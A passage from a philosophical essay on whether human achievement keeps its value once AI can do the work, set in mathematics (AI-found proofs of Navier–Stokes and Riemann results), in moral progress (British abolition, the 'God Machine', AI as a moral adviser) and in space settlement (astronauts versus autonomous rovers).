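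On Gowers's account, some mathematicians stand to lose more, though his view may sound friendlier to AI. Someone who wants to understand a problem can still do so after an AI has found the proof, but someone whose main ambition is to *solve* it can't do that in the same sense once anyone can get a solution by asking. Weinreich similarly says that solutions matter less to mathematicians than the act of solving problems, just as an athlete's job is less to win than to play well. The problem-solver can turn to another problem, as long as AI hasn't already solved all the worthwhile ones.

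### Credit for discovery

Being first is the benefit of discovery that AI most clearly takes away, since only one person or team can have it. The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how much people care about being first, even when AI has done much of the work on both sides. OpenAI recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority for their version of the Euler problem and claimed the Navier–Stokes result for itself, though it doesn't intend to seek the prize money. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa said he was happy for Buckmaster but "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

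His remark illustrates the loss argument well. He and Córdoba had a method and had done most of the preparation, so they or someone else might well have taken the last step within a few years. This is harder to say of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for 167 years. If they would never have proved it unaided, AI gave them a proof without taking an achievement away from them.

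AI may also affect the discoveries that people still make for themselves. Weinreich describes an experiment by the mathematician Ronnie Cheng, who finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and then gave the same project to an AI system called Danus before releasing the paper. Danus had no access to his work but found an equivalent proof. This does not make Cheng's paper less of an achievement, since he found his proof himself. But the next time he starts a similar project, he will know that he could get the proof without finding it himself, and he may wonder why he should spend months looking for it.

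In June 2026 a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that credit and responsibility continue to belong to people, not automated systems. It argues that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

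The rule is a sensible way to make sure somebody answers for mistakes. It also fits Navier–Stokes fairly well, because so much of the method came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But a rule about credit can't determine who had an idea. Alpöge can take responsibility for the chain of theta lifts and deserves credit for steering Claude towards it, but by his own account Claude suggested it.

Protein structure prediction was an easier case. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had spent about fifty years trying to predict the shape from the chain. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for doing this with AlphaFold, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. Hassabis and Jumper were obvious people to honour because they had led the work on a system for this one task.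 But AlphaFold had learned from around 170,000 structures that laboratory scientists had worked out over decades. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize in science, so nearly all of those scientists went unrecognised.

AlphaFold also gave biologists results without an equal gain in understanding. It predicts a protein's final shape, which is what most of them want to know, but it reveals much less about how the protein folds into that shape.

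### Grief for a solved problem

Some mathematicians admired the Riemann proof but also felt it as a loss. Alpöge himself wrote of losing "a principal guiding light", although he thought something greater was beginning. Yates compared the news to waking up and finding that a mountain he had always seen from his bedroom window had disappeared.

Mathematicians might have felt much of this loss if a person had proved the hypothesis, since the problem would be gone either way. Andrew Wiles also described a sense of loss after proving Fermat's last theorem, a problem that had been with him since childhood. AI adds the fear, which Yates goes on to express, that all the other major problems may soon be solved too. When Wiles finished, other mathematicians still had plenty of problems to work on that no machine was about to solve.

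Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, seems to have accepted that this is coming. Weinreich reports that he stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them research careers, and that he is taking leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Weinreich objects to treating mathematicians as passive when they could still choose to resist. But a person can accept that a way of life is ending and still grieve for it, as Lederman does for the dialects of Val Camonica.

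### A community that can do the work

New results can drive researchers out of a field even when people, not AI, produce them. In the 1970s Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject in large numbers, and some advised their students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He didn't think he had exhausted the subject, and he partly blamed himself for writing papers that were too hard for newcomers to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others understand his methods and published fewer of the results himself, which he thought did far more for the subject.

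An AI that solves problems by the hundred could have the same effect on many fields at once. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, argues in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians, because its goal is human understanding. He says he thinks about his own ideas without AI, since ideas have to grow over years, like children. Weinreich worries more about money, asking why a university would keep hiring costly professors if it could get papers without them, and how anyone could persuade politicians to fund mathematicians if research did not need them.

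If the community disappeared, the other goods would be at risk too, because nobody would be left to explain the proofs or judge which new questions were worth asking. Tao points out that AI learned its mathematics from theories that people had refined over centuries. Future systems may not depend on people in this way, so the argument is stronger as a reason for caution now than as a permanent defence of the profession.

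Weinreich proposes rewarding people for understanding instead of for being first. Any mathematician who could show that they understood a piece of work as well as an author would be entitled to co-own it, even years after publication. Journals would have to find ways to test these claims, which would take a lot of time, though he thinks mathematicians would have more time. The idea fits Pritchard's account of understanding as an achievement, and it would work equally well for proofs that AI had found.

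The American writer Ted Chiang imagined a more extreme version of this in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a very short story that the journal *Nature* published in 2000. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose intelligence was enhanced before birth at their parents' request, now make all the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary brains can't take in. Some human scientists have left the field. The others interpret metahuman publications from cryptic translations, or take metahuman devices apart simply to find out how they work.

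The editorial considers the objection that this is a waste of time, like researching how to smelt bronze when steel tools are readily available. It replies that humans are not competing with metahumans and might notice uses that metahumans overlook. It ends by reminding readers that the people who invented the enhancement were no smarter than the readers themselves.

Chiang's scientists discover almost nothing themselves, but they know more truths than any scientists before them. Interpreting metahuman ideas is difficult and takes skill, so each success is an achievement. The scientists may never reach full understanding, because some of those ideas might be beyond them. The mathematicians trying to make sense of the Riemann proof are better off, since they can inspect the Lean code and Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument enormously. Whether that lasts will depend on whether people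 can still grasp AI's best ideas.

### What waiting would cost

If it is valuable for people to make discoveries themselves, perhaps they should sometimes wait to do so rather than let AI make them first. The harm caused by waiting varies greatly. Cancer, for example, kills about 10 million people a year, or about 27,000 a day. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated 9.7 million deaths in 2022, and the Global Burden of Disease study estimated 10.4 million in 2023.

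Suppose an AI could find treatments that would prevent 30% of these deaths, and that scientists working without it would find the same treatments ten years later. If we waited for the scientists, 3 million more people would die each year, or 30 million in all. If 100,000 researchers shared in the discovery, 300 people would have died for each researcher's chance to take part. Many of those 300 would soon have died of something else, but even if the treatments had given each of them only ten more years, the loss would be 3,000 years of life per researcher.

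These numbers are invented, apart from the number of deaths, and the real difference would probably be smaller because new drugs need years of clinical trials, whoever discovers them. Scientists could also do the decisive work in partnership with AI. If that took one year longer than AI working alone, the number of lives lost to the delay would fall to 3 million. That is still far too many to justify the delay, and hardly any cancer researcher would disagree, since most of them want a cure more than they want to find it themselves.

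Pure mathematics is very different. Quanta Magazine points out that the singularities in the Navier–Stokes equations have no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules, which the equations ignore. Yates doesn't expect the Riemann proof to change many people's lives. If people had taken another fifty years to prove the hypothesis, the main loss would have been that many mathematicians who longed to know the answer would have died without it. David Hilbert is supposed to have said that if he woke up after a thousand years of sleep, his first question would be whether anyone had proved it. The loss would have been real, but people could reasonably accept it for the sake of discovering the proof themselves.

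The *Leiden Declaration* asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving the values of their subject "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". In pure mathematics, it could well be. A university department or a whole field could agree to leave certain problems to people, as climbers leave some routes free of fixed ropes. This would not make the mathematicians more useful, but they would keep the discovery and the understanding as well as the hard work.

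However, AI's progress in medicine may depend on its work in mathematics. The declaration's signatories note that mathematics attracts AI developers because computers can check formal proofs, which provides an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training. Developers hope that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general. If the developers are right, keeping AI out of mathematics could delay systems that might one day find a treatment for cancer. If they are wrong, people could keep much of pure mathematics for themselves with little harm to anyone else, but they would have to persuade several very large companies not to work on the famous problems.

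## Moral progress: can it be done for us?

A fifty-year delay in ending an injustice harms its victims every day, while the same delay in proving a theorem harms hardly anyone, so the wish to do things ourselves is much harder to defend in moral matters than in pure mathematics. But it is also less clear that anyone else could do all the work of moral progress for us. A doctor can cure a patient who knows nothing about medicine, whereas nobody can make a society kinder unless its people change.

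### Four kinds of moral progress

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, collect changes that look like moral progress, such as the decline of slavery and the end of the cruellest punishments, and sort them into ten types. Most of the ten concern how people think. One is better moral concepts, such as the concept of sexual harassment, which let victims say what was wrong with how others treated them. Another is "proper demoralization", when people rightly stop condemning things like lending money at interest or marrying someone of another race.

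Dividing moral progress into four broad kinds is enough for asking who can bring it about. Outcomes improve when fewer people are murdered or enslaved, and institutions improve when laws and courts treat people more fairly. Beliefs improve when people understand right and wrong better. Motives improve when people more often do the right thing because it is right.

Buchanan and Powell think the cause of an improvement affects whether it is moral progress. If a change in the environment had wiped out the germs behind many deadly diseases, the world would be better, but they would find it strange to call this moral progress. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to all free men in the empire, possibly just to raise taxes and recruit soldiers. They are willing to call that moral progress, but not "in the robust sense", which requires people to use or improve their moral powers,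 such as moral reasoning and motivation. Murder rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. If people at first killed less only because kings punished killing and they could gain more by trading peacefully, the early part of that fall was not robust progress either.

If an AI ended an injustice without anyone's help, that would be like the disappearance of the germs. If people had built the AI to make money, it would be closer to Caracalla's edict. Humanity wouldn't have made robust moral progress in either case. But the definition of robust moral progress can't show that anything important would be missing, since the people who escaped the disease would be just as glad to be alive however it ended.

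Buchanan and Powell also think it is a mistake to picture moral progress as movement towards a final goal. If they are right, AI could not complete moral progress the way it might complete physics, though it could take over the work of making things better.

### How slavery ended in the British Empire

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, set up a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. One of them, Thomas Clarkson, interviewed sailors in the ports and bought shackles and thumbscrews in a Liverpool shop to use as evidence. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it. Families gave up slave-grown sugar, and in 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 but let slavery continue.

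Enslaved people were fighting slavery too. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791, and in 1804 the colony became the independent state of Haiti. In Jamaica, the enslaved Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe organised a strike for Christmas 1831. It grew into a rebellion of perhaps 60,000 people, and the authorities killed about 500 of them, many after hasty trials. Historians widely credit the rebellion with hastening the Act of 1833, which freed about 800,000 people. Most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The government gave the owners £20 million in compensation but nothing to the people they had enslaved.

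Buchanan and Powell write that the British Empire abolished slavery without bloodshed, unlike the United States, where around 700,000 soldiers died in the Civil War. This overlooks the bloodshed in Jamaica. In *The Perpetual Struggle*, Buchanan gives resistance a larger role. He thinks the struggle between hierarchies and the people who resist them is a major cause of change in morality itself, because both sides argue in moral terms.

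Self-interest may also have helped the cause, since some scholars think economic motives lay behind abolition. Buchanan and Powell still think the moral appeals contributed, because the campaigners succeeded against people who stood to lose a great deal. So abolition was probably robust moral progress. It was also an achievement by the same standards as the eradication of smallpox, since it was difficult and thousands of people knowingly worked towards it.

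### If an outside power had freed everyone in 1787

Suppose a vastly stronger power had arrived in 1787 and ended slavery in the British colonies overnight, permanently and without hurting anyone.

| Kind of progress | What people brought about themselves | What the outside power would have brought |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Freedom for about 800,000 people by 1838 | Freedom half a century earlier, with nobody killed |
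| Institutions | Laws against slavery that Parliament had passed | The same laws, which people would obey as a conquered country does |
| Beliefs | A large public that thought slavery wrong and could say why | The news that a powerful stranger thought it wrong |
| Motives | People who gave up sugar, or risked their lives, for the freedom of others | At first, mostly fear of the stranger |

The outside power achieves far better outcomes. Buchanan and Powell use the term "meta-moral progress" for learning to make moral progress by cleaner means, and no means could be cleaner than the outside power's. Their theory therefore favours the outside power in one way and the campaigners in another.

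The southern United States after the Civil War is a rough historical parallel. The federal government abolished slavery there against the will of most white voters and gave Black men the vote. After it stopped protecting them with troops in 1877, the southern states gradually took the vote away. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Buchanan and Powell distinguish complying with a moral norm from merely conforming to it, and most white Louisianans had only conformed. The parallel is imperfect because the federal army, in which about 180,000 Black soldiers fought, was hardly an outside power. One could also conclude that the troops simply left too soon.

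Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, thought it mattered who won freedom. Urging Black men to enlist in 1863, he wrote that "Liberty won by white men would lose half its luster," a blunt statement of achievement value. But he also told his readers there was no time to delay. He wanted Black soldiers to help end slavery sooner, and never suggested that anyone should stay enslaved until Black people could end it alone.

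### The God Machine

An outside power could also change people's mental states directly. In 2012 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, explain that it acts only when someone is about to decide on a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape, or has just done so. It then makes the person change their mind or forget the idea. People can still commit petty theft or evade taxes, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse.

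On a Jamaican plantation, the machine would have stopped every overseer from torturing or raping anyone. Slavery could hardly have survived without that violence. But the planters would have kept their land and held the same opinions, and they could still have cheated their workers out of wages.

The bioethicist John Harris had already made the main objection in response to their earlier proposal that safe and effective treatments to make people more moral should be compulsory. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) quotes God in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people can choose the good only if they are free to fall, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must."

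Persson and Savulescu answer with a case based on an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. A mechanism in his brain would have changed his decision if he had been about to choose wrongly, but it stays idle. He decides for the same reasons as anyone else, so it is hard to see why he should get less credit. Similarly, they think a person who chooses to stay in a room, not knowing that the door is locked, stays there freely.

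Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies with the example of a passport that someone has secretly cancelled. The owner never tries to travel, but Harris thinks she has still lost something. He is right that she has lost a freedom, but it doesn't follow that she stays at home less willingly, and virtue seems to depend on willingness. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that Harris often seems inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters.

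In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection, that the machine could make people unfree even if it intervened only when they chose to act immorally, because somebody would hold power over them. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine, although they would have the machine block any attempt to legalise killing or torturing innocent people. This part of the dispute is about who governs, and someone could share Sparrow's worry without caring whether people achieve things themselves.

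If Frankfurt is right, people who never seriously consider murder would keep their virtue under the machine. But they might have trouble being sure of it if they knew about the machine, since they could wonder whether it had intervened in their own minds. The people it did stop would be no better than before. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine is not moral enhancement, because it removes the ability to do wrong without strengthening the motive to do right. It would improve outcomes and little else, but they thought this was enough. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as writing that any loss of freedom "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims".

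Other methods might change motives. Persson and Savulescu hope that drugs could one day strengthen people's capacity to feel sympathy when they have reason to. Harris doubts that such treatments could be selective enough, since a sound morality includes some strong aversions, such as an aversion to a person who tortures someone we love. He prefers upbringing and education. But parents and teachers also shape motives from outside, and we still credit children with their later good deeds. If a drug had made the Jamaican planters sympathetic enough to free everyone they enslaved, they would still have done it themselves, just as Serena Williams won the matches that her father had prepared her for.

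### Doing right on someone else's word

Beliefs seem easy to get from others, because people learn most of what they know that way. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses why relying on others like this seems odd in ethics. Someone can ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe the answer, but it seems important to make up one's own mind about whether it is wrong to eat them.

Suppose a planter asks a wise friend whether slavery is wrong, hears that it is, and frees everyone on his estate without thinking about it further. On Hills's account, he has done the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth because he didn't do it for the reasons that make it right. Kant said something similar about a shopkeeper who gives the right change only out of self-interest. The planter may have much better motives than the shopkeeper, but he still doesn't understand why slavery is wrong.

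The planter lacks moral understanding, which Hills explains as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why slavery is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about cases that are similar but not identical. The planter would show that he lacked this last ability if he freed his slaves and then saw nothing wrong with binding them to six more years of unpaid work, which is roughly what Parliament did in 1833. Hills compares understanding to know-how, like knowing how to swim, which people acquire by practising and seldom from a description.

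Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that relying on others in ethics poses any special problem. In one of her examples, an engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. In another, a girl who is unsure whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her asks someone else. They all have reason to distrust their own judgement, because interest or loyalty may bias it. Other people may also be better at noticing unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

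Some cases of relying on moral advice do seem disturbing. A man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. Sliwa argues that people are alarmed because he didn't know the answer, and that, given his ignorance, there was nothing wrong with believing his friend.

Hills can accept much of this. She thinks that some people judge so badly that they should do as a better judge tells them, and that deference is sometimes acceptable, though usually not ideal. Richard Chappell grants in *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) that testimony at best gives people knowledge, but doubts that they would understand more by disregarding it. Kenneth Boyd goes further and argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that people can gain moral understanding through cooperative testimony.

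The people on the planter's estate are free whichever side of this dispute is right, but the dispute bears on whether freeing them was much of an achievement for the planter. He had to give up a great deal of money, which was hard, but his friend supplied most of the competence that led him to the right decision.

### AI as a moral adviser

The planter's friend could now be a machine. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues described Delphi, a system they trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Given a description of an action, Delphi returns a short verdict, for example that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save your child is okay, and that killing one to please your child is wrong. These verdicts are almost exactly what Hills calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim without reasons.

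Chatbots give reasons as well, and people find them persuasive. In another study from 2025, Danica Dillion and three colleagues had 900 Americans rate advice on dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated the advice of OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. These ratings measure how convincing the advice was, but convincing advice can be wrong. The same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that chatbots favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

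Newer models may not have these faults, but people can't check their moral advice the way they checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no program can certify an ethical argument. An adviser's record on questions people have already settled is a poor guide to the new questions on which moral progress depends. People therefore have a practical reason to understand the argument themselves, besides whatever value understanding has for its own sake.

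Buchanan and Powell stress that people have often been wrong about morality and probably still are, so they think any current view of moral progress should be provisional. An AI trained in 1750 on everything written by then would have learned mostly from authors who took slavery for granted. If everyone had deferred to it, the Quakers' arguments against slavery might have taken longer to spread. A more capable AI might have reasoned beyond its sources and recognised that slavery was wrong before most people did.

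An AI advising people on slavery would at least have had no plantation to protect. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France. She writes to her daughter as a loving grandmother, then mentions with approval that the leader of a local tax protest has died on the wheel. They take this as a sign that extreme inequality can destroy people's sympathy for their neighbours. This is Sliwa's point about bias on a larger scale, and a good reason to consult an adviser from outside the hierarchy, though the companies that build AI have interests too. But an AI might lack the victims' first-hand experience, which Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* is important for moral understanding. Equiano could describe a slave ship from experience, whereas an AI would have only descriptions like his.

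Some moral questions may not have a single right answer for an AI to find. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that values often conflict, leaving several reasonable options, none of them best. He thinks there may then be good reason to leave the decision to people, who express and develop their characters by choosing.

### The people who would have to wait

If an AI could end a great injustice tomorrow, and people could end it by themselves in thirty years, the victims would have a strong objection to waiting. They have a claim to be free now, and it would be wrong to prolong the injustice so that other people can earn the credit for ending it.

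In the 1820s most leading British abolitionists favoured gradual emancipation, partly because they thought enslaved people needed preparing for freedom. In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, a campaigner from Leicester, replied with a pamphlet called *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. About 800,000 people were enslaved, so each year of delay added about 800,000 person-years of slavery.

This objection is stronger than the one about cancer. Most patients waiting for human scientists to find a cure would be dying of a disease nobody had given them, whereas enslaved people would be suffering while the people who owned them, or who bought the sugar they produced, improved themselves. Those people would have no more right to delay than a thief has to keep stolen money longer because returning it in his own time would be better for his character.

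Wanting credit for moral progress would also spoil the achievement. A climber may reasonably be sorry that someone else reached the summit first, but an abolitionist who was sorry that the slaves were freed before she could free them would have cared about the wrong thing.

Knutzen's view that justice gives people no reason to continue the human story supports the victims. He says the same of past wrongs, though people ought to remember them and make amends. People have many of their moral goals only because something has gone wrong. The chance to abolish slavery is no reason to be glad it existed, whereas a physicist can be glad that nature is hard to understand. Knutzen allows that goals like freedom and lasting peace are only partly moral, so people might still have something to achieve there once the injustices were gone.

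Victims may choose to wait if they want to win their freedom themselves. But even if most of the people enslaved in Jamaica had wanted to wait, they could hardly have made that choice for a child on the next plantation.

### What people would still have to do

The victims' objection does not apply to understanding, because nobody has to stay enslaved while others acquire it. If an outside power had ended slavery in 1787, the British could have spent the next fifty years working out why it had been wrong, and might even have found this easier. Buchanan and Powell point out that when a society bars people from education and skilled work, it also prevents them from showing what they can do, which seems to confirm the prejudice against them. Some success against injustice may therefore have to come before most people can see how unjust it was. Buchanan and Powell also think that improvements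 without any moral motive can prepare the ground for genuine moral progress.

Buchanan and Powell argue that moralities which include outsiders are likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions, and that people can lose them if harsh conditions return. Louisiana shows how much people can lose when the majority never accepted a moral change. This is a good reason for people to do the moral work themselves, but only an instrumental one, because a God Machine that never broke down would keep slavery from returning whatever anyone believed.

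Still, two societies that both have such a machine could differ in what would happen if it stopped working. Nothing would change in the first, while the second would reopen its slave markets within a week. Neither has any victims as long as the machine runs, yet most people would rather belong to the first, and probably not just because machines break down. Perfectionists like Bradford and Hirji can explain this preference, since the people in the first society use their practical reason well and those in the second do not. Becoming like the first society is difficult, as Louisiana's history suggests, so it would be a real achievement. An AI could help by teaching and arguing, but it couldn't make the change for them.

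Some institutions also need people to do things for themselves. Tasioulas thinks that living well is mainly a matter of engaging successfully in worthwhile activities, and a government could not provide that by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He values democracy partly because taking part in it affirms that citizens are free and equal. He thinks accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. He thinks a robot judge would be different, even if its sentences were less biased than those of human judges, because the rule of law includes an ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens, and a robot is not a fellow citizen.

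His argument is more about citizens' status than their achievements, but it limits what others could do for them. An outside power could write an excellent constitution and prevent anyone from breaking it. The citizens would still have to serve on juries and argue among themselves before elections, because those activities are part of what makes the constitution good.

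## Space settlement: going there and sending machines

If people took an extra century to settle Mars by themselves, the delay would not wrong anyone the way gradual emancipation wronged the people who stayed enslaved, because nobody's freedom or cure depends on settling Mars. Space settlement might therefore be the project people have the best reason to carry out themselves rather than leave to machines.

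"Reaching space" can mean exploring it, living in it, or filling it with something of value. Exploring space means finding out what is there, so only the result matters, since a photograph of Pluto shows the same mountains whoever or whatever took it. Living in space requires people to be there but not to make any effort, because a person could sleep all the way to a comfortable room on the Moon. Filling space with something of value, such as a great many happy lives, also requires only the result, and on some views the lives need not be human. AI could in principle provide all of this, but the word "settle" suggests that people got there and made a home by their own skill, which AI could not do for them.

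### "Because they are hard"

In *Not because they are easy, but because they are hard*, the American president John F. Kennedy (1962) told a crowd in a Houston football stadium why the United States had chosen to go to the Moon. The title gives his best-known reason, which sounds much like Bradford's view that difficulty is worth seeking. He added that the goal would "organize and measure the best of our energies and skills" (quoted in Astronomy magazine). The rival most interested in that measurement was the Soviet Union. Kennedy had set the goal in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet pilot Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space.

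Apollo's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back, so a machine would not have met it. The Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing there in 1966, and few people remember it.

About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme at its peak, more than 30,000 for each of the twelve men who walked on the Moon. It cost about $25 billion, or more than $250 billion at 2020 prices. Seamstresses from a company that made girdles sewed the spacesuits to within a millimetre. They share in the achievement, as the health workers who searched for smallpox share in its eradication. Most of the difficult and skilled work happened on the ground, so Apollo would have been a great achievement even if the crews had only been passengers on the way.

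### Pilots or passengers

When NASA recruited test pilots for Project Mercury, its first crewed programme, other test pilots mocked the job because the capsule could fly itself. A chimpanzee called Ham went up three months before the first American astronaut. Chuck Yeager, the first person to fly faster than sound, reportedly called the men inside "spam in a can". The astronauts did not want to be passengers, and they demanded a window and proper manual controls. In 1963, Gordon Cooper needed both to line up his return to Earth by hand after his capsule's automatic system failed.

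Soviet engineers trusted their pilots less. Because doctors feared that weightlessness might disturb Gagarin's mind, the engineers locked his manual controls with a three-digit code. They put the code in a sealed envelope for emergencies, but he never needed it. As a flier, he was somewhat like the helicopter passenger on Everest, although he had trained for a year and accepted a real chance of dying.

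Apollo's onboard computer, designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complicated the quarrel. It had about four kilobytes of working memory, and on 20 July 1969 it steered Apollo 11's lander through most of the descent. Unneeded radar signals overloaded it, but its programmers had designed it to drop minor jobs and keep the essential ones, and engineers in Houston who recognised the resulting alarm told the crew to carry on. Then Neil Armstrong saw that the lander was heading for a field of boulders, took over the steering and flew on to a smoother place. Even then, the computer converted his hand movements into thruster firings. The historian David Mindell points out in *Digital Apollo* (2008) that the commanders of all six landings took over in a similar way.

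The computer did most of the flying, but Armstrong and the programmers made the judgements that success depended on. The computer was therefore a tool, though a very active one. A machine can now choose a safe landing spot, as Armstrong did. When the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, its landing system compared camera images with a map and steered to a safe spot without a pilot.

### The case for sending robots

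The astronomer Martin Rees and the science writer Donald Goldsmith think robots should do most of the exploring because they can do it better, at far lower cost and without risking anyone's life. In *The end of astronauts*, an essay that shares its title with their 2022 book, they accept that astronauts represent a triumph of imagination and engineering and inspire young people to study science. Reason's *The End of Astronauts* (2022), a review of the book, mentions that robots don't get cancer from cosmic radiation or miss their families. The Hustle's *Will astronauts become obsolete?* compares the roughly $2.75 billion cost of the Perseverance mission with more than $100 billion for a crewed Moon base. That comparison is crude, because a rover and a base do different things, but the gap is very wide.

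Goldsmith and Rees concede that people still have some advantages over robots, mostly in cognition and decision-making. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The End of Astronauts*, they expect these advantages to keep shrinking.

Defenders of human spaceflight reply that people can do far more than robots. Steve Squyres, who led the science team for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, wrote that most of what his rovers did on a perfect day would take a person less than a minute. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford argued in *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency* (2012) that Apollo had produced far more science than the robotic missions. Apollo's crews brought back 382 kg of rock and soil, while three Soviet robots brought back about a third of a kilogram in total. Apollo 17's astronauts drove 35.7 km on the Moon in three days. Perseverance took five and a half years to drive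 45.22 km on Mars, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

Telescopes provide evidence for both sides. In *More machine than human?*, a review of the book, Beichman (2023) notes that astronauts were critical to the success of the Hubble Space Telescope, which they repaired in orbit. The James Webb Space Telescope was launched without help from astronauts.

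The dispute over whether to send people or robots into space is mostly about how much science a given budget will buy, and on that measure the case for robots gets stronger every year. It has less to do with achievement than it may seem. People design a rover, choose where it goes and interpret what it finds, so its discoveries are theirs, just as Galileo, not his telescope, discovered Jupiter's moons. Replacing human judgement with AI weakens people's claim to a discovery more than replacing human bodies with robots does. An astronaut on Mars who did exactly what an AI told her would have less claim to one than a geologist in California who picked the next rock for a rover to drill.

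### Where both stood in late 2026

In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's new Moon programme and the first time anyone had travelled beyond low Earth orbit in 53 years. Their capsule, Orion, had already made the trip without a crew in 2022. David (2026) reports in *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand* that the commander, Reid Wiseman, said the earlier flight had shown the machine could get to the Moon, and that his crew had learned most about how four people live in it. The Mercury astronauts had to fight for manual controls, whereas the Artemis II pilot, Victor Glover, was grateful for a turn at them.

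*Artemis II in pictures* (Cutmore, 2026) reports that Artemis III, which NASA plans for mid-2027, will stay in Earth orbit to practise docking with commercial landers, and that Artemis IV could put a crew on the Moon as early as 2028. NASA won't choose between SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers until tests show an obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). The programme cost about $93 billion from 2012 to 2025.

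Software now does more of the driving on Mars. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the distance record for any vehicle on another world. Its AutoNav system had evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the way, compared with about 5% for Opportunity, the previous record holder. Mark Maimone, one of the engineers, told NASA JPL that the rover had been "making its own decisions about the path". Since October 2023, AI software has also adjusted the rover's schedule on the spot to account for conditions and how long each job really takes, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. This has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

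AutoNav plots a course between waypoints that planners on Earth have picked. *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) mentions a 2025 test in which a generative AI model picked the waypoints too. People still decide which region to visit and why, so Perseverance is still their tool. The science team is now sending it to an area called Idubi, where they hope to find traces of ancient hot springs. If AI also chose the region, framed the hypothesis and interpreted the rocks, people would be reading about Mars instead of exploring it.

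### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, take automation much further. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no aliens in a universe so large and old, by showing how easily one civilization could reach millions of galaxies. Their two main assumptions are that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that machines can also do any task people can.

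The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space, where it is made into mirrors that collect more sunlight to power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each load of rock takes five years to become working mirrors and that half of the planet is usable. Because the growth is exponential, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, and most of it would go in the last four.

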